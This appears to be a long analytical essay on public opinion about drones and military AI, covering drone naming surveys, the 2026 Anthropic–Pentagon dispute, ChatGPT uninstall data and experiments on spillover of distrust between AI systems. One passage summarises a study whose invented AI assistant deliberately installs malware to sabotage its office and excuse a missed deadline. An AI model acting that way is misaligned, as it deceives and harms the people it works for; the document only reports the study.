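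Familiarity is a plausible explanation. In the first two surveys, 92% of people had heard of drones, but only 59% had heard of UAVs and 37% of UASs. If the industry's campaign to replace the word "drone" had succeeded, its product might have become slightly less popular.

The later samples matched the country on characteristics such as age and race, but they came from online panels rather than a random draw of the population. The researchers also excluded between a third and a half of potential participants in these samples for failing attention checks. This makes the answers more reliable, but it may hide some of the effect of a name. Finucane and colleagues found that people seem to rely more on feeling when they are hurried, so a loaded word might matter most to the inattentive people who were excluded.

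### Reactions before a purpose is named

The surveys up to 2018 also asked people for one or two concerns and hopes before describing any purpose. Researchers sorted the answers from the representative 2016 sample, and here the name made a clear difference.

| Mentioned by | "Drone" | "UAV" | "UAS" | "Aerial robot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern: privacy | 52% | 24% | 28% | 30% |
| Concern: deliberate misuse | 31% | 18% | 25% | 17% |
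| Concern: reliability | 11% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Hope: police or military use | 27% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Hope: services such as delivery | 46% | 34% | 34% | 41% |

Toscano was therefore partly right. "Drone" brought misuse to mind more often than the other names did, and the misuse category included war as well as spying and crime. But people who mentioned police or military use as a hope evidently did not think it reflected badly on the technology. PytlikZillig and colleagues note that earlier polls had found Americans rather positive about military drones, and people who approve of drone strikes have little reason to reject delivery drones because of them. The industry's preferred names prompted different worries, about breakdowns and missing pilots. Those names did not remove the military association either, since one participant hoped that fewer soldiers would die because of UASs.

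In the terms of the first section, the word "drone" made some harmful uses more accessible, but people did not treat those uses as diagnostic when they judged a plan to sample water. Outside a survey, a person who notices a drone over the garden has to guess its purpose, so support for a described purpose may not show how that person feels. In the 2019 survey, people did answer general attitude questions that used one of the four names before they learned the purpose. However, the published comparison of names covers only later questions, such as those about support and trust.

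Other research suggests that people's first reactions to drones are slightly worse than their considered ones. The German Aerospace Center's *What do people think about drones* reports its survey of people in six European countries, whose general attitude to drones improved slightly between the start and end of the questionnaire. In a public dialogue for the UK government, participants were surprised by how many civilian uses drones had, and meeting operators reassured them. Neither project compared different names for drones, so neither can show whether thoughts of missile strikes contributed to the initial wariness.

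Privacy worries probably shaped early American restrictions on civilian drones more than fear of military drones like the Predator did. California limited flights over private property after complaints about photographers near celebrities' homes. Texas restricted the use of drones to observe businesses after an environmental activist caught a meat plant dumping blood into a river. The Texas restriction seems motivated more by a desire to protect companies than by fear of weapons.

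All the experiments on names took place in the United States or Australia. The word "drone" might well have a larger effect in the parts of Pakistan and Yemen that American drones have bombed.

### Since the war in Ukraine

In 2013 the civilian drone industry could say that its products and the military's were different machines, but that is much less true now. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have dropped grenades from ordinary camera drones and built flying bombs from the parts hobbyists use for racing drones. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a steep rise since early 2024 in the use of small, cheap drones to kill civilians deliberately.

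A large consumer market makes motors, cameras and skilled pilots easier for an attacker to find, so some concern about civilian drones is better justified than it used to be. This risk is a good reason to track who flies drones near airports and crowds, but a weak reason to oppose a hospital that delivers blood by drone.

*ICARUS* (2023), a Philippine paper on search-and-rescue drones, warned that the use of drones in Ukraine could turn the public against using them for rescue, but did not measure this. German surveys show little sign of such an effect. *Was denken die Deutschen über Advanced Air Mobility?* (2022), a representative survey by the aerospace industry association BDLI, found in April and May 2022 that acceptance of civilian drones had risen since 2019. Most respondents favoured drones for humanitarian aid or farming and were more sceptical about deliveries close to home. *Can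 Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) reports telephone interviews with 1,001 Germans later in 2022. They also rated civilian drones rather positively, although most worried about criminal misuse and privacy. Table.Media's *BDLI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the association found 60% in favour and support still growing, but also a persistent fear of terrorist attacks.

Attitudes look similar closer to Russia. More than 8,000 people answered surveys in six northern European cities, including Riga, Tartu and Gdansk. Drones Magazin's *Drone Survey Results* reports that emergency and medical uses were consistently the most acceptable. All About Industries' *Citizens in Europe Welcome Drones in Life-Saving Operations* notes that people in Helsinki worried about crime and privacy.

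These results make a collapse in support unlikely, but they can't rule out spillover. Drones became more familiar and more useful in these years, which may have raised support by more than the war lowered it. Many Europeans have also watched Ukrainians defend themselves with drones, so the military association may be partly positive. The 2025 German survey took place before September of that year, when Russian drones entered Polish airspace and reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport. A proper test would remind a random half of respondents about the war before asking everyone about civilian drones.

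### American restrictions on foreign drones

The United States has restricted many civilian drones for reasons that have little to do with public feeling. A law passed in December 2023 barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, with some exceptions. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of unacceptable security risks. New foreign models can no longer get approval, but people may keep flying the drones they own, and shops may sell models approved earlier. The following month the commission exempted some drones until January 2027, including models that the Pentagon had vetted.

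Officials feared that foreign drones could send images of sensitive sites abroad, or that a manufacturer could disable them remotely. They also did not want to depend on China. Its largest drone maker, DJI, supplies most of the drones that Americans fly. DJI denies that its products are a threat and asked the government to examine them.

The rule reflects a security judgement, which may be right or wrong, rather than stigma. It depends on where a company makes a drone, and the same government promotes American drones for many of the same jobs. Fear of China does not as easily explain why the rule includes drones from allied countries, which suggests that officials also wanted to protect American manufacturers. Farmers, police forces and rescue teams that rely on DJI may have to pay more when they replace their aircraft, even if nobody in their area objects to drones.

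## Military contracts and the public's view of AI products

Many AI researchers feared that autonomous weapons would turn the public against their whole field, much as drone companies feared that a military word would put off civilian customers. In July 2015 they signed the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. They called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that most AI researchers had no wish to build such weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so, which could create "a major public backlash against AI" and reduce AI's future benefits to society.

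The letter's signatories predicted an indiscriminate backlash. GBH (2015), an American public broadcaster, reported that one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the idea of robots tracking and killing people "repulsive" and thought it could turn people against AI research and robots in general. A copy of the letter from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, lists 2,981 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories. These researchers knew the technology well, but they cited no research on public opinion.

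Events in early 2026 offer a partial test of the signatories' prediction. The Pentagon fell out with one AI company and reached an agreement with another, which gave people a reason to think about military AI and the chatbot on their phone at the same time. But both events concerned contract terms, and neither company had announced that its chatbot would control a weapon, so a small public reaction would not prove the signatories wrong about what would happen if a company did.

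### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was already a military supplier when the dispute began. Its chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the armed forces and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The company refused only two uses.

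One was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He said Anthropic had offered to help improve it.

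The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Amodei, it threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the label, which the government usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

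Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

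Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If that is roughly right, this case resembles encryption, where government decisions did more damage than public feeling.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are much the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. It would run the models only on remote servers, which it said would make them unusable in a fully autonomous weapon.

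The contract's wording is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons bars the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that later changes cannot weaken the contract because it refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. On 2 March the company added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data.

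The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold. Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy," according to Futurism. Users therefore had some reason to doubt OpenAI's assurances, although nothing in the agreement supports the idea that ChatGPT was about to fly armed drones.

### What a 295% rise means

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). News outlets around the world reported the figure. For every 100 people who removed the app on Friday, 395 did so on Saturday, but this doesn't show what share of all users left.

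The effect on total use depends on how many people normally delete the app, which Sensor Tower did not publish. If one user in 1,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to about four, and 996 would still have the app. Sensor Tower also estimated that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. At the same assumed normal rate, those four days would remove an extra 0.8% of users.

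Sensor Tower's own estimates of use suggest a loss of about this size. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17%, but the comparison date Lee gives is a Monday, when many people use ChatGPT for work. The anger was easier to see in Apple's App Store, where one-star ratings rose 775% on the Saturday, although such ratings take little effort to leave and campaigners can organise them.

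At the same time, Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, more than doubling over the two days, and the app reached the top of Apple's US App Store. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users, so Claude could have doubled its own by attracting fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's.

The Pentagon dispute does not explain all of Claude's rise. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's App Store in late January and had entered the top ten by mid-February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that Claude was still fifth in Google's app store on 2 March, while ChatGPT was second.

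### How long the effect lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the US App Store by mid-March, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy* called the backlash "short-lived." But app store rankings mainly reflect new downloads, and the deletions continued for longer. According to Sensor Tower estimates reported by AIChief, uninstalls were up 413% year over year in March and 132% in April.

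These increases are large partly because ChatGPT had many more users to lose than in 2025. It had 168% more monthly users in January than a year earlier, and 78% more in April. Uninstalls in April were 2.32 times the previous year's, while users were 1.78 times as many, so each user was roughly 30% more likely to delete the app than a year before. If user growth in March was between the January and April figures, uninstalls per user that month were between 1.9 and 2.9 times the previous year's.

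The surge in deletions seems to have lasted several weeks and mostly faded by the end of April, while the total number of users kept growing. Growth was slowing, but ChatGPT had been losing market share to competitors well before the deal. 9to5Mac cites an estimate by Apptopia, another app analytics company, that ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Some of the later uninstalls are probably part of that longer trend.

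### The QuitGPT boycott

Some of the people deleting ChatGPT were already angry with OpenAI. A campaign called QuitGPT began in early February, weeks before the Pentagon agreement. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) traces it to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to a political fund supporting President Trump. Campaigners also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. On their website, they said the chatbot contributed to mental health crises and accused the company's leaders of dishonesty. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* adds objections to lobbying against state AI laws and to the technology that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had provided to the Israeli military.

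After the agreement, the campaign put the military first in its new appeal. The appeal, which a supporter reposted as *QuitGPT*, had the headline "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal," although most of the text that followed was about donations and ICE. On 3 March, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

The size of the boycott is uncertain. Everything PR reports that the organisers counted 700,000 pledges in the first weeks and, after the Pentagon agreement, put the number of people taking part above 2.5 million. Nobody has verified either number, and the second includes people who had only shared news of the boycott. OpenAI has published no figures for cancellations. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign as still active in June. The 700,000 pledges came before the Pentagon agreement, so the campaign's total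 is a poor measure of how many people objected to military AI.

### Whether people rejected AI or OpenAI

Most of the evidence suggests that people were rejecting OpenAI. QuitGPT asked supporters to move to "a more ethical chatbot competitor like Gemini, Claude, and open-source chatbots," and users posted guides to transferring accounts to Claude. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose 9% over the same two days, although Google had no part in the dispute. If fear of military AI had spread to chatbots in general, Claude and Gemini should have lost users too.

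These figures don't distinguish people who gave up chatbots altogether from those who deleted one app and installed another. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow individual users, or at least measure the total use of all chatbots. The growth in downloads of other chatbots makes a large overall decline in use unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

The competitors also had military ties. Amodei said that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon had offered its staff a military version of Gemini since December 2025. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, for a workforce of about 3 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI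 laboratory, had both signed the 2015 letter. Supplying these chatbots doesn't necessarily contradict the letter, which opposed autonomous weapons, because staff use the platform mostly for routine work such as logistics and personnel.

People who switched from OpenAI to Claude to avoid military AI altogether chose badly, but those who wanted a company that would refuse certain uses had a reasonable basis for switching. Their choice was closer to a judgement about a company's conduct than to technological stigma. Distrust of Monsanto was partly such a judgement too, but leaving OpenAI was easier than avoiding Monsanto because a rival product was free and took minutes to install.

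### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the same day that uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped. News of the war may have made OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon seem more alarming, and the effect of the war cannot be separated from that of the deal in the uninstall figures. The Washington Post reported on 4 March that Claude was central to the American campaign. The government had given its agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, so the armed forces could still use Claude.

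The worst known incident was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, describes how Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

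Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so the public does not know whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, or whether a slower process with more human checking would have caught the mistake. Outdated intelligence can mislead a human analyst as easily as a machine, but AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them.

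There is little sign that Claude lost users after these reports. It was still second in the App Store in mid-March, and AIChief reports that its downloads over the few months to late April were about 11 times those of a year earlier, although that period probably began before the war. This suggests that association with a war is not enough to drive people away from a chatbot, but many users may never have heard about Claude's role, and others may have given Anthropic credit for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

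### Which military uses people accept

App data don't measure what people thought about military AI. The best recent survey of those views is reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, before the Pentagon dispute and the war, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland). Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and in how much the AI did without a person.

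| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Works with a human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people gave the non-lethal uses higher average ratings than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the AI became more independent, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself had the lowest rating everywhere. Its average was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The question described a defensive system, and people would probably have been less willing to accept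 an offensive one.

Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that predicted support for the six uses taken together. Each figure below is the difference in support, in scale points, associated with a one-point difference in that attitude, holding the other attitudes and the respondent's age, gender and education constant.

| Attitude | Difference in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
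| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |

People who think AI benefits society are much more likely to accept its military uses. Moral opposition to machines that kill hardly predicted support for the six uses as a whole, but its link to support for the system that destroys enemy units by itself was about eight times as strong. People who object to "killer robots" apparently don't extend the objection to software that reads satellite images, so their opposition is selective, at least within military AI.

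### Why fear of AI went with more support

People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military uses, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The questions about risk covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. People who scored three points higher on these questions gave military AI about 0.3 points more support on average, other things being equal.

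Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does. Or people who give AI a high risk score may only be saying that they consider it important, and so could also expect it to be useful in war.

Some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which might also explain the positive link between the answers on risk and those on military AI. This tendency could also help explain the positive link with confidence in international rules, which the researchers had not expected either. The survey was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

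### Why the survey cannot measure spillover to civilian AI

Jungherr and colleagues found a strong link between seeing benefits in AI and accepting its military uses. They were trying to explain opinions of military AI, and they treated general views of AI as a possible cause. The link does not establish influence in the other direction, from weapons to everything else, which is what worried the 2015 signatories.

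The figure of 0.45 is also only a correlation. As with attitudes to bombs and reactors, influence could run in either direction, or a general liking for technology could shape both attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot make causal claims. Their questions about benefits also covered topics such as economic growth and government planning, and someone who is pessimistic about AI's effects on those may still want an AI system to check a scan for tumours.

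Earlier American surveys suggest that people's views of civilian and military AI can differ. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 1,000 people in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Those who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and, like the nine-country survey, only compare different people's attitudes.

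A survey experiment could test the 2015 prediction by measuring how a message about military AI changes opinions of civilian uses, such as medical diagnosis or tutoring. Only some versions of the message should name a company, because the reaction to OpenAI suggests that people may blame the supplier before the technology.

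## Experiments on whether fear of one AI spreads to others

App data can't show whether the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon deal changed people's opinion of AI in general. Psychologists have studied this spillover more directly, by describing one AI's misconduct and asking people what they think of other AIs. Other researchers have tested whether warnings that a future AI might kill everyone change people's views of the AI they already use. These are separate questions, because a person may generalise from one chatbot to another but see no connection between a translation app and a machine that could end humanity.

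### An assistant that sabotages its office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two experiments in the United States, with about 720 people in the first and 684 in the second. Participants read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts colleagues' work, and many of them are scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download specialised software, and the day passes normally. The researchers also randomly varied whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

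Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do bad things, such as breaking the law against instructions, and good things, such as saving someone at risk to itself. They also rated how much it deserved respect and similar consideration. Finally, they answered the same questions about a wider group. In the first experiment, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, whichever matched the story. In the second, where the assistant was named Ezal, everyone rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general."

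The table gives the average ratings for bad conduct. The last column is the spillover ratio from the first section, which here is the change in the group's rating divided by the change in the assistant's.

| Assistant in the story | Rating of the assistant: neutral story → sabotage | Rating of its group: neutral story → sabotage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (first experiment) | 2.63 → 4.53 | 2.74 → 3.93 | 0.63 |
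| Human (first experiment) | 2.67 → 5.30 | 2.67 → 3.49 | 0.31 |
| AI named Ezal (second experiment) | 2.38 → 5.17 | 2.51 → 3.61 | 0.39 |
| Human named Ezal (second experiment) | 2.70 → 5.58 | 4.05 → 4.15 | 0.03 |

One AI's sabotage raised the rating of AIs in general by 1.10 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. A human's sabotage hardly changed the rating of humans in general. Participants who read about the AI's sabotage also thought AIs deserved less consideration, and the average fell from 4.28 to 3.65. The rating of AIs' good conduct fell less, from 4.95 to 4.73. The paper reports this drop as statistically significant, but its standard errors suggest it could be due to chance.

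The "double standard" in the paper's title appears only in the second experiment. In the first, blame spread to both human assistants and chatbots, and the two increases did not differ by a statistically significant amount. For the second experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name, widened the groups and asked everyone about both groups. Any of these changes might explain why blame did not spread among humans that time.

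I suspect that what participants already thought of the wider group mattered most. They had known humans all their lives, so a story about one more dishonest office worker told them almost nothing new about people. They had met far fewer AIs, so one example could reasonably change their opinion of AIs more. They also expected worse conduct from humans to begin with. The story of the AI's sabotage changed opinions more than the story about the human, but participants who read it still rated AIs in general at 3.61 for bad conduct, below the 4.05 that humans received after the neutral story.

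The experiments measured moral judgements right after a short invented story. They did not measure whether people would stop using a chatbot or want the government to restrict one. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, many for failing to identify whether the assistant was a human or an AI, so those who remained were probably more attentive than most newspaper readers.

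### When a government algorithm fails

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung had already found a similar pattern with mistakes, across 13 experiments with a total of 3,724 people. They used algorithms that decide who receives public benefits, and based several of their texts on real news reports.

In one experiment, 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, working for the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

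The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.48 points (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.8). Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the effect is modest, at roughly 0.36 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had the same effect.

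Every group in this experiment read about a failure. People might have expected Kentucky's algorithm to do badly even without hearing about Arkansas, in which case the difference would reflect a general dislike of algorithms rather than spillover. Longoni and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment with 403 people, some of whom also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms therefore have very little in common.

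| Text about a failure in Michigan | Expected error by another algorithm | Expected error by another person |
|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Failure, plus a statement that the systems or people differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The statement that the algorithms differed removed most of the gap, and what remained was not statistically significant. This supports the researchers' explanation that people see algorithms as much alike and so treat one failure as informative about the next, which makes the failure more diagnostic, in the terms of the first section. If people simply distrusted algorithms, learning that the algorithms differed should not have reassured them. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored badly, and a separate sample of people working or trained in technology also showed the effect.

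In another experiment, participants expected fewer errors from Ohio's algorithm when they read that it would only assist a person who made the final decision (4.30) than when they read that it would decide alone (5.39). This is weaker evidence about spillover, because a human check might actually catch mistakes.

The effect could cost people money by deterring them from applying for benefits. One group of participants read about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, then said how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Another group read about a human official and said how likely they would be to apply if they would face one. The algorithm group said they were less likely to apply, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among parents asked about support for poor families, the difference was a full point. These are stated intentions,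 and someone who urgently needs the money may apply anyway.

Generalising from one AI to another is sometimes sensible. If Kentucky bought the same program as Arkansas, a fault in one state would be good evidence of a fault in the other. Many AI products also run on a few companies' underlying models, so a chatbot's failure may reveal something about a tutoring app with a different name. The inference weakens as the systems become less alike. Sabotage by an office assistant is weak evidence about a program that only looks for tumours on X-rays, and neither group of researchers asked about a system that different.

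This may help explain why ChatGPT's users apparently distinguished between companies, while participants in these experiments generalised from one AI to others. Users knew the rival products by name and had just heard that Anthropic had refused some of the Pentagon's demands, whereas participants who read about Ezal had no information about other AIs.

### Headlines about the end of humanity

Catastrophic-risk framing presents AI mainly as a possible cause of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The AI in these warnings usually does not exist yet, so people may think the warnings have nothing to do with the AI on their phones, or they may see today's products as early versions of what they fear.

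The largest experiments on this framing tested nearly the opposite worry, raised by some critics, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

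Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms to society, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

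The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed average answers, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance if the headlines had no effect.

| Judgement | February | May | June |
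|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a serious impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The June survey also asked about this on a ten-point scale, but the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The results for immediate harms were mixed. The fall of 0.42 points in May came close to supporting the critics' worry, but it did not reappear in June's larger sample.

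The second row matters most for spillover. In February, belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points while belief in catastrophe rose by 0.28, a ratio of 0.64. In June the ratio was 0.48, but the rise in concern about immediate harms could be due to chance. If the effect is real, warnings about a future AI make people slightly more suspicious of present systems. Hoes and Gilardi later concluded that the February question mixed how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, which makes the result harder to interpret.

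Immediate harms worried people more than catastrophe did. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. The University of Zurich says in an article about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people can distinguish theoretical dangers from concrete problems and take both seriously. The data support this, since answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters. But fear of one kind of risk could still increase fear of the other, even in people who can distinguish them.

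People can worry about a harm without rejecting the technology. Someone can become more concerned about biased hiring software and still want AI to translate a menu. The experiments also measured feelings toward AI, support for regulating it and willingness to sign a petition, which would be better measures of backlash. However, the main article doesn't include estimates of how the headlines about catastrophe affected these outcomes or the perceived benefits of AI.

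An earlier American experiment did test general support for AI. James Bingaman and colleagues (2021) told some people that AI brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% in this group and 58% among people who read neither this message nor a favourable one. The three-point difference is small, but the warning was a single sentence, and a longer, more vivid one might have had a larger effect. The study also came before ChatGPT gave most people direct experience of a capable AI.

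### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined a stronger treatment than five headlines, an hour of argument. It compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who also raised counterarguments.

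Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The width of the bands exaggerates this change, since the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

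The people who knew least about the topic changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people with little previous knowledge raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers changed theirs more.

The audience's reactions are a poor guide to the public's. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of such an outcome was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

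There was also no control group. So many more people moved up than down that chance is an unlikely explanation, but some may have given a higher answer because they felt the speaker expected it. Soares co-wrote the study, so he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The biggest gap for the question of backlash is that the survey had no questions about ordinary AI. The event probably made some people more afraid of future AI, but nobody knows whether they used ChatGPT less afterward.

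### Messages that change what people plan to use

The experiment that comes closest to testing use is about how much electricity AI consumes, rather than catastrophe. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could one day use as much electricity as the Netherlands or Argentina. Others read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and a control group read neither. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

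The warning lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and its effect on humanity by 10.5 points. It also lowered people's intention to use chatbots over the next six months by 9.3 points and raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. But it did not significantly change people's preferences between AI-enabled and ordinary thermostats, fridges, security cameras or washing machines.

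Most of these results look like a response to the specific complaint about energy use. The text named ChatGPT as an example of a technology that uses a lot of energy, so people who care about the climate had a reason to plan to use it less. The lower rating for AI's effect on humanity may be spillover, but people could also have counted environmental damage as harm to humanity. If they had turned against AI in general, they should also have become less keen on an AI fridge, and there was no clear sign of that.

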